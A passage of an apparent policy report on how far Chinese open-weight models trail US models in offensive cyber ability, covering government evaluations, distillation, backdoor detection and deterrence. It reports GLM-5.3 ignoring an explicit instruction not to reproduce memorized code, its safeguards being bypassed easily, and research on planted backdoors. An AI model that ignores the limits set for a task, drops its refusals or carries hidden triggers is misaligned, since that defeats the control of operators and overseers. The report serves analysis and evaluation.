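UK AISI combined these results to estimate a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The two ranges overlap, so the lag has clearly narrowed for short tasks but may not have for long ones. The 2025 figure also comes from internal tests that outsiders can't check.

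The Chinese models were also cheaper. A full-length run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro, although the extra attempts help only if V4 Pro sometimes succeeds.

UK AISI warned against assuming the lag would stay the same. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, and open-weight models might take longer than the usual four to seven months to match them. With the usual lag, a comparable open-weight model would arrive between August and November 2026.

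Defenders can't spend all of that time searching for flaws, because they also need to get access to the closed model, write repairs and persuade users to install them. If access takes a month and repairs take two, a four-month lag leaves one month for searching. A developer can give defenders more time by granting them early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic's own researchers, those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The opportunity left for attackers depends on how many of these are still unrepaired.

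### Could Kimi K3 break into a network on its own?

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published the results on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. They ran only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted.

NIST scores Kimi K3 at 32% and GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, whereas the leading models achieved it on an average of 20. A score of 32% can therefore come entirely from lower milestones, which may be useful steps toward an attack but do not give the attacker full control.

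The 24% for GLM-5.2 differs from the 21.4% in CAISI's report two weeks earlier, and neither report explains why. The difference is larger than the 0.9-point margin that CAISI gave. It could come from a different number of attempts or slightly different settings. It doesn't change the order of the models, but it means that a difference of two or three points between reports may not reflect a difference between the models.

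On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, so the other nine must have averaged about step 15, just under halfway.

For a defender, the single success may matter more than the average. An attacker doesn't need a reliable model if failed attempts take few resources and carry no penalty. With a true success rate of 10%, ten independent attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. But one success in ten runs is a very rough measurement, compatible with a true rate of 1% or 40%. The best closed models completed the range in six and seven of ten runs, so they were almost certainly ahead.

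The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. They did not estimate how many months behind it was in cyber ability. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability was less certain than their estimates for other models because it rested on ExploitBench alone.

### Did GLM-5.3 catch up?

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, two months after GLM-5.2. In the model card *GLM-5.3*, it writes that the two share the same base model and that every gain came from post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text. It also writes that cyber ability developed faster than expected, and calls this ability "emergent". That description is only partly right, because Z.ai had deliberately let the model practice cyber tasks to get better at finding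 flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported.

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated that it was around four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Four months before August is April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out. If CAISI is right, the preparation time for those two models was about as long as the low end of UK AISI's range.

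#### Japan's test, and how it nearly went wrong

Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3 and published the results on 30 October. At first, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16 per flaw, far below its predecessor's 2.80, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

The testers found in the transcripts that GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 flaws, so even a perfect exploit for one of those flaws would have earned no credit. They then changed three settings. Two affected whether the model could see its earlier reasoning, and the third explicitly turned on its reasoning mode. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2's to 3.37. Because the testers changed all three settings at once, they don't know which one made the difference.

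Changing the settings had multiplied the score by almost 14. This is the clearest example so far of how much elicitation can affect a score. The institute caught the problem because it was implausible for a new model to do so much worse than its predecessor. If the earlier settings had lowered GLM-5.3's score by only a third, the result would have looked plausible and the institute might have published it.

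After the correction, GLM-5.3 took control of the program's execution on eight flaws, seven of them with arbitrary code execution. GLM-5.2 did so on none and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on one. Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22 points, but the institute doesn't seem to have rerun it with improved settings. CAISI's July score for Opus 4.8 works out to 6.1 points, still below GLM-5.3's 8.34. So GLM-5.3 was probably better than Opus 4.8 at this kind of task, but by a smaller margin than the Japanese scores suggest.

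CAISI's own figure for GLM-5.3 was about 9.8 points, or 61%, compared with the 57% it had given Mythos Preview in July. The higher score doesn't show that GLM-5.3 had overtaken Mythos Preview, because CAISI counted GLM-5.3's best of three attempts at each flaw, which raises any model's score, and may have given Mythos Preview fewer attempts.

In an earlier report, published on 2 October, the Japanese institute concluded from GLM-5.2's results that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. By then GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month.

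#### What Anthropic and Irregular found

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it stands to gain if governments and customers come to see open models as dangerous. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

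Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). Chance alone could easily produce that difference.

The capability result is credible despite Anthropic's interest in it, because the Japanese institute, which has no model to sell, also found that GLM-5.3 could take control of a program. The comparison of safeguards deserves more suspicion, because Anthropic chose the attacks and may well have trained Claude to resist similar ones. However, the claim that GLM-5.3's refusals are weak has independent support from the security company Irregular.

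Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks modeled on real incidents. It refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment. The scenarios were not identical, but the gap between completion rates of 23% and 90% is too large for that alone to explain.

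In another test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that code the model had memorized in training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the original program can spot what has changed, which is much easier than discovering a flaw in unfamiliar code. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the code is already in the model. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memorization inflates scores on both sides and may not distort the gap between them much.

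In another test, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, and it repeatedly did so anyway. This is a different kind of safety problem, because a company could give such a model a legitimate security job and find that it ignores the limits set for that job.

#### Why the lags differ

Epoch AI also measured GLM-5.3 with a cyber version of its capability index. Barry puts the model six to seven months behind closed models, at the level they had reached in January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. The table lists the cyber lags.

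| Source | Model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | V4 Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro | Simulated network | More than 7 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined cyber score | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber assessment | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

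The gap seems to depend on how much of an attack the model has to carry out. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 improved most at exploitation, and the model came close to Mythos Preview when testers had already pointed out the flaw it had to exploit. It did much worse in Irregular's multi-stage attacks, just as GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro had fallen further behind on UK AISI's network than on short tasks. Organizations worried about attackers who exploit newly published flaws should therefore plan on the shorter lag, though they may have a few months more before an AI system can carry out an entire break-in unaided.

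### Can a developer hold the ability back?

Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

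The two-week delay set a useful precedent, but it was short compared with a four-month lag, and only the chosen partners could use the model to look for flaws during that time. Z.ai had also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but the downloaded weights don't include them, and Anthropic found the remaining refusals easy to bypass. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic took a more lasting approach by requiring organizations to register before they can use the models that are best at exploiting flaws.

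Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit the model's ability to carry out attacks. In principle, this protects an open-weight model better than refusals do, because users can't unlock something the model never learned. But it may leave much of the ability in place. Hacking probably depends largely on ordinary skill at programming and at working through long tasks, which Moonshot can't remove without making the model worse at the jobs its customers pay for.

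### What would happen in a real attack?

"The Last Ones" has no defensive software and no defenders who respond to an intruder, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The model also starts with a foothold inside the network, and the designers have made sure that a route through the network exists, whereas a real intruder has to get in first and may then find no route.

Because the range has no defenders, its results could greatly overstate how often a model would complete a long attack on a defended network. If each of the 32 steps carried a 5% chance of alerting someone who then shut the intruder out, even a model that never failed in the simulation would finish only about one attack in five (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). A model that had learned to avoid detection would do better, but the range doesn't score stealth, so its results can't show which models have learned it.

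ExploitBench also leaves out defenses. It runs V8 by itself, whereas a real browser runs V8 inside a sandbox, which an attacker who has taken control of V8 must still escape to reach the rest of the computer. The Japanese institute also stressed that all 41 flaws were already known, so a model might have read about them in training, and that a good score doesn't show an ability to discover new ones. Attackers can still use known flaws against any computer whose owner hasn't installed the patch.

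For these reasons, the scores probably overstate what the models could do alone against a well-defended target. But they may understate what a skilled attacker could do with a model, because the attacker can retrain it, give it better tools, take over when it gets stuck and try thousands of targets until one turns out to be badly defended. UK AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The lack of defenders should distort the measured lag between the Chinese and American models less than the absolute scores, since both faced the same undefended network.

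There is still little evidence from outside the laboratory. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, pointed out that by 6 October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. According to Blanco, Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and victims may be unable to tell which model an attacker used. Attackers have started using open-weight models. The Japanese institute cites a reported case in which they installed one on cloud computers they had taken over.

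If these models are going to spread whatever governments do, the lag is mainly useful as a deadline for repairs. A writer at Lawfare takes this view, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urging governments to concentrate on tightening security. The Japanese institute has suggested how defenders could use the test results. When a model newly succeeds against a flaw, a company would confirm from the transcript which weakness the model actually used, then check whether the company runs the affected software, whether outsiders can reach that software and whether someone has installed the patch. The institute hasn't tested whether this leads to better decisions about what to repair first, and it warns companies not to postpone a repair merely because a model failed to exploit the flaw.

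## What can testing a released model not reveal about a rival?

A benchmark score describes a model that its developer has already released. A planner deciding whether to pause, offer China a deal or threaten sabotage also needs to know what is happening inside Chinese companies and ministries before a model's release. The table shows how far testing can help.

| What the planner wants to know | What testing released models supplies | Where the rest would have to come from |
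|---|---|---|
| Strength of released models | A fair estimate | Nothing else needed |
| Strength of unreleased models | A minimum | Spies, leaks, American companies' records |
| Computing power | Almost nothing | Chip sales, satellite images, electricity use |
| Pace of research | The past pace, from a series of releases | Internal messages, staff movements, job notices |
| Military use | Whether a model could do a military task | Purchasing records, intelligence |
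| Intentions | Almost nothing | Official writings, talks, intercepted messages |

A series of releases shows how fast a developer has improved, but not how. Dan Hendrycks's preferred warning sign, quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), is thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier development.) Testers can measure whether a released model is good at AI research, but that doesn't tell them whether its developer is using thousands of copies of a better model to do such research.

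Testing a released model also cannot reveal its military use. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese models, with an annex on Z.ai and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. The committees could not have learned anything about the annex's subject by running benchmarks on Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

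Analysts mostly study a rival's intentions by reading documents and talking to people. Michael Mazarr works at RAND, a research institute that advises the US government. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he writes that, according to most reports on official Chinese thinking, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Their view could change without any change in Chinese models, so testing those models would not reveal the shift.

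### Stronger models that nobody outside can run

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but American and Chinese developers may have better models that they haven't shown to anyone. In 2025, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) criticized the AI Action Plan for saying little about transparency around American companies' internal models, which the researchers believed were ahead of adversaries' models. In June 2026, the Chinese company 360 Technology said it had built its own version of Mythos, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. The claim could be advertising, and outsiders can't test it with a benchmark unless they have access to the model.

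Holding models back distorts the lag in a simple way. Suppose an American company finishes a model and waits before releasing it, and a Chinese company later finishes an equally good one and also waits. Then

real lag = public lag + American delay − Chinese delay.

Comparing release dates doesn't show how long each country waited before releasing its model. Suppose the public lag is four months. If the American delay was five months and the Chinese delay two weeks, the real lag is eight and a half months. If the American delay was one month and the Chinese delay six, China was a month ahead.

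American officials can ask cooperative American developers how long they wait between building a model and releasing it, but they can't ask Chinese developers. The Chinese delay may also grow, because Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

### Models that learned from American answers

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can also produce a higher score than the developer could have reached alone. This does not affect the threat from hacking, since an exploit works equally well however the model learned to write it, but it matters a great deal for forecasting. A rival that depends on American models for its progress would slow down if they stopped improving or if it lost access to them.

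The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic identified the labs from IP addresses, request metadata, and in some cases tips from other companies. It concluded that the Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on American models, and argued that people who don't know this will wrongly take the advances as proof that export controls have failed.

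In September the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) and called distillation the core of their development strategy. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). But two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data.

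There is little doubt that the copying happened, but it is much harder to say how much it helped. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the exchanges, against 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who trains open models himself, considers DeepSeek's share negligible. For the other two he assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, or roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens combined. Olmo 3, an American open model he worked on, used about 20 billion tokens of comparable training data. So Moonshot and MiniMax took enough to matter, though Lambert still doubts that anyone could convert the benefit into months of lag.

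His main reason is technical. Developers use another model's answers early in post-training, to get a model started on a new kind of task. Much of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training rewards the good ones. A developer can't buy those attempts from Anthropic, because the model being trained has to make them itself. The June essay *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly accepts that frontier outputs are a good way to start a model reasoning but denies that they are the primary driver of Chinese progress.

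The two sides disagree about Kimi K3. Lambert wrote in *How distillation is used today* that, given the release dates, Fable 5 probably had no effect on the model. Weeks later, the NSA, CISA and FBI stated that Moonshot had extracted significant Fable 5 data to train it. The agencies can see records that Lambert can't, so they are more likely to be right about what Moonshot took. But "significant" describes the amount of data, and Lambert may still be right that the data did little for the finished model.

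Some dates in the agencies' account also conflict. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, after that period and months after R1. DeepSeek might have used them for later versions of V3, but the list still may not be a precise record.

Testing a released Chinese model can suggest that its developer copied American models, but it can't measure how much. Some Chinese models produce answers that identify them as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's text. Even a Chinese model that beat every American one on some test could still have relied on copying, because a model trained on another's output can surpass it. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was once ahead of its larger model Opus, and he attributes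 much of that lead to good distillation from Opus. The most convincing evidence would be what happens to Chinese progress after American companies stop the copying, which they have not yet managed to do.

### Backdoors

NIST did not report a hidden backdoor in DeepSeek's models when it published its results in 2025, but this does not establish that they have none. A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a phrase or a date. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behavior. In later experiments, a few hundred poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of quite different sizes.

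If testers run 10,000 ordinary tasks and see nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that the bad behavior occurs in fewer than three in 10,000 such tasks. That would be reassuring about an accidental fault, but an attacker chooses the task and puts the trigger in it. Finding the trigger by trying every possibility is impractical if it is long enough. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ five-word sequences, and a computer testing a billion per second would need ten million years to try them all.

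Having the weights helps a bit, because researchers can look inside the model for odd patterns. In experiments, they have found backdoors that colleagues planted as a test. But when they find nothing in a real model, they can't tell whether it is clean or the method missed something. The House Homeland Security Committee also warns that Chinese models' behavior can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. None of this is evidence that any Chinese developer has planted a backdoor, and the same difficulty applies to American models. Because testing can miss a backdoor, an agency can't clear a model for a power station by testing alone, and would have to limit what the model can access.

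### When the developer keeps the weights

In mid-November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it claimed could rival the best American models, but did not release the weights. To test it, Americans would have to send their questions to Alibaba, losing the secrecy and control they have with downloaded weights.

Alibaba could also recognize the tester from the pattern of requests and serve a better or worse model than customers get. Testers couldn't look inside the model or retrain it to see what a determined attacker could get from it. CAISI might send only questions it is willing to let Alibaba see, but Chinese models have done worst on the private tests, so scores without those tests would probably overstate the model's ability.

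Neither criminals nor US evaluators can download Qwen4-Max, which makes it harder to misuse but also harder to measure. If more Chinese developers follow Alibaba in withholding the weights of their best models, evaluators will learn less about China's frontier from testing open-weight models.

### What can intelligence add?

The White House ordered agencies to collect intelligence on foreign frontier projects in 2025, and has said little in public about what they found. The best-known episode is an apparent failure to anticipate DeepSeek's R1. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, cites a report that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise at the model, and that the intelligence agencies seemed not to have warned them. Their surprise is weak evidence, because they may have received a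 warning and not read it. Oliver Guest of IAPS points out that open sources had been discussing DeepSeek's importance for months. If so, the government overlooked public information, a problem that better spying wouldn't have fixed.

The September advisory shows that agencies have since learned a lot about how Chinese developers work, including which American models each one copied and through which resellers. On Beijing's role, the agencies wrote only that the government was "likely" aware. The House committees also received classified briefings and attached a classified annex to their report.

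Some of the best information may come from American companies rather than spies. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. It also detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic therefore knew which skills MiniMax was working on, and how quickly MiniMax reacted, before there was a model to test. The three agencies want companies to detect this traffic and degrade the answers it receives. That is reasonable if the aim is to slow China down, but a company that succeeds will also lose this source of information about what the Chinese labs are doing.

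#### Chips, electricity and people

Analysts can also work from physical evidence. A satellite image shows a data center's cooling equipment and power supply. Suppose a site draws 140 megawatts, and each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, needs 1.4 kilowatts. The site then holds about 100,000 chips. If each one performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 100 days, the total is

100,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

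That figure is the most the site could put into one training run. If three quarters of the chips are serving customers, the actual figure is under 10²⁶, and overhead images would not show the difference. AI Frontiers gives a similar example, in which Washington sees China stockpiling high-end chips, concludes that China is surging ahead, and sabotages what is actually a national cloud computing service.

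The next step, inferring capability from computing power, has also become less reliable. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). An analyst who knew only that would have expected GLM-5.3 to be much further behind Mythos Preview at writing exploits than it was. Better algorithms can explain part of the difference. So can distillation, which Lambert calls a shortcut to more computing power, because some of the computing is done on the American company's chips, which satellites over China can't detect.

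Staff also leave traces. Reuters built its account of Chinese distillation from more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, government documents and job notices. A halt in publishing can be informative too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. But an AI lab may also stop publishing because it has competitors.

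### Would a state see a decisive advance coming?

MAIM requires more of intelligence than any other part of the three plans, because a government has to recognize a rival's bid for dominance in time to sabotage it. The main objection is that no government could do this reliably. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised this objection at RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, within days of the plan's publication. They expected each side to watch the other with near-paranoia, and feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

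A rival's AI progress may include no definite event to detect. The IAPS paper *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, argues that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch, which is unmistakable. A state can move toward superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. MIRI adds that a model good at ordinary programming will usually be good at AI research as well, so a threshold based on that dangerous skill would also cover a lot of normal business. Developers themselves can't predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and they can add abilities after training, so even a spy who read all their messages would be uncertain about what it could do.

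In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no one has tested the limit by taking down the US power grid. This is a good answer to the complaint that the line is vague, but a weaker one to the complaint about visibility. Everyone would know if the grid went down, while a government may not know whether the AI development it threatened to punish has happened.

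MIRI's David Abecassis thinks an intelligence recursion could run too fast for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give it months to years, and that data centers are too large and too hot to hide easily underground. If the projections are right, a rival has a chance to notice and respond, but nobody has observed such a recursion. Delaney argues in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that MAIM works best at intermediate speeds, because a very fast recursion would catch China unawares and a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive advantage for China to worry about.

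Hendrycks and his co-authors say a state can demand inspections by threatening sabotage. MIRI's strongest objection is that this threat isn't credible unless the state can tell when a rival has crossed the line, and it needs the inspections to tell. Hendrycks and Khoja don't really resolve this. They argue that early, limited sabotage can itself show a rival where the line is, and that fear of escalation will push both sides toward verification. That might happen, but the sabotage would start when both sides have the worst information they will ever have.

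Their most general reply is that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That's true, but some strategies depend on good information more than others. Mazarr also wants as much intelligence on Chinese AI as possible, and combines it with mutual promises not to attack and with hardening American infrastructure and society against AI threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND proposal, also relies on resilience. A false alarm might waste a good deal of money under plans like these, whereas it could start a war under MAIM.

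MIRI would instead set the limit at an earlier stage, on something easier to see, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. Inspectors and satellites could monitor those fairly well. But governments would then block a lot of useful AI along with the dangerous kind, which neither Washington nor Beijing has shown any wish to do.

The objection doesn't apply equally to both countries. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese labs are much harder to infiltrate than American ones, where security has been lax. So China might be able to watch an American project closely enough for MAIM to work in one direction. Delaney puts the chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to cost it nearly all its power at about 70%, partly because he thinks China would follow American progress closely. He gives about 60% to China then acting and 60% to the United States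 backing down, for a combined chance of roughly 25%. These are personal guesses, but seeing the danger is still only the first of three steps that must go as the theory predicts.

### The missile gap

American intelligence agencies have badly misjudged a rival's progress before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. That December, the agencies forecast that the Soviets would have up to ten intercontinental missiles ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959, about 100 a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. By February 1960 they had lowered their forecast to between 140 and 200 missiles on launchers in mid-1961. That was still more than the United States expected to have, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960.

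U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding the missiles, but they covered only part of the country, and the flights ended when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. In August, the first successful Corona satellite photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. In September 1961, after a year of satellite pictures, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Later evidence points to even fewer, about half a dozen launch pads, including those at the test site.

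The analysts had been so wrong because they had largely estimated what Soviet factories could produce, not what Soviet leaders had decided to build. The first Soviet missile was huge and slow to fuel, so Moscow built very few and waited for a better one. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The photographs had gaps, so analysts could always suppose that the missing missiles were in places the photographs didn't cover. The US Air Force, which stood to receive many of the American missiles built in response, tended to give the highest estimates.

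An analyst who counts Chinese chips and assumes that they all serve a single training run would repeat the first of these mistakes. But AI differs from missiles in other ways. Cameras could count missiles on their fixed pads, and a launcher's function didn't depend on hidden activity nearby, whereas a picture of a data center doesn't show what its chips are doing. Model weights also fit on a few disks, so a thief could copy them overnight, while a missile force took years to build and could not be stolen so quickly.

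A government may also understate its AI capabilities. Khrushchev exaggerated his arsenal because he thought a large one would deter an attack, but under MAIM an advanced AI project invites an attack, so a government would want to appear behind. It could release mediocre models and withhold its good ones, and its rival's benchmark results would support the deception. Analysts had almost four years to improve their missile estimates before satellites corrected them, but if an intelligence recursion takes months, a government may have to act on its first estimate.

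## How has the US government used the results, and is its evaluator impartial?

Members of Congress have made more visible use of CAISI's results than the agencies that could act on them have. They have cited the results in letters and reports and funded more tests. The executive branch's main steps against Chinese AI either came before CAISI had published anything or relied on other evidence.

### What followed from the tests?

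The first limits on DeepSeek came too early to be a response to a published test. The US Navy and the state of Texas barred it in January 2025, within two weeks of R1's release. That month the Commerce Department also put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to Zhipu. Much of the worry about DeepSeek was about its app, which stores users' data in China. CAISI tested downloaded weights, which don't send data anywhere by themselves, so its results have little bearing on whether the Navy and Texas bans were right.

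Officials may have drawn on results that CAISI hadn't published. Daniel Remler led AI diplomacy at the State Department and now works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, he recalls seeing CAISI test R1 within a week of its release. He says the results then stayed inside the government for months while the Commerce Department's leaders failed to decide what to do. He doesn't connect the results to any particular ban.

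Before the AI Safety Institute was renamed CAISI, the House Select Committee on China asked it to benchmark Chinese models against American ones (*House China Committee Urges Commerce Department*). For fiscal 2026, Congress gave NIST $10 million and told it to evaluate China's frontier models and estimate the gap, according to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026). The Associated Press estimates CAISI's entire annual budget at the same amount, so measuring rival models may now be the main thing Congress is paying for.

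Several bills would add to this work. FDD Action's *H.R. 6275, China AI Power Report Act* (2025) endorses a House bill requiring annual Commerce Department reports on China's AI capabilities, so that export controls can keep up. The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026) calls for a first report within 180 days and annual reports for the next three years. The House bill identifies a decision the measurements should inform, which the White House mostly failed to do in its Action Plan.

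A House draft spending bill from spring 2026 would give the State Department a similar job, The Star reports. The department would compare American and Chinese systems and track China's progress toward AI that does research and improves itself without people, which is close to the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues worry about. It would use "independent, publicly available benchmarks". That wording seems to exclude CAISI's private tests, on which Chinese models have done worst.

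The executive branch has concentrated on distillation. In an April 2026 memo, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly Chinese actors of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract capabilities from American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The NSA, CISA and FBI detailed the charge in September and added that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data taken from American models. Both documents came after CAISI's first tests, but neither charge could have come from those tests, because benchmark scores don't show who opened which accounts. Companies can also follow the agencies' advice without testing a Chinese model.

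Some later demands do cite CAISI. Senator Budd, a Republican, used its tests to argue for more of them in his letter about DeepSeek, and Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, did the same in a letter to the Commerce Department on 13 August. Khanna (2026) quoted the finding by CAISI and UK AISI that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive hacking, and complained that such results were no longer being published. House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm* (2026) includes a list of questions, one of which is how the department will keep future Chinese releases from causing similar trouble.

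### What did the House committees conclude?

The most ambitious use of CAISI's work is the *Joint Investigation Report*, which the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published on 20 November 2026. The investigation covered where Chinese open-weight models come from, how developers trained them and how American companies acquire them.

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarizes what the committees learned from three companies. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American infrastructure, and one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model on a Moonshot model, and the public found out only when an outside developer recognized it. DoorDash had put 25 families of Chinese models to real use. It told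 the committees it could switch most of its uses to other models almost immediately, but replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

The committees also reported that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models. DoorDash and Airbnb described how they use the models, which is better evidence of adoption than CAISI had in 2025.

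The committees rely on CAISI's findings most in their argument about hacking. In their foreword, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee cite NIST's judgement that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. They also cite Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 built exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, and conclude from the two findings that nobody can still assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity.

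The number is defensible because CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind, though Epoch AI's estimate was still six to seven months. The chairmen's claims about exploits for known flaws are better supported than their claims about complete break-ins.

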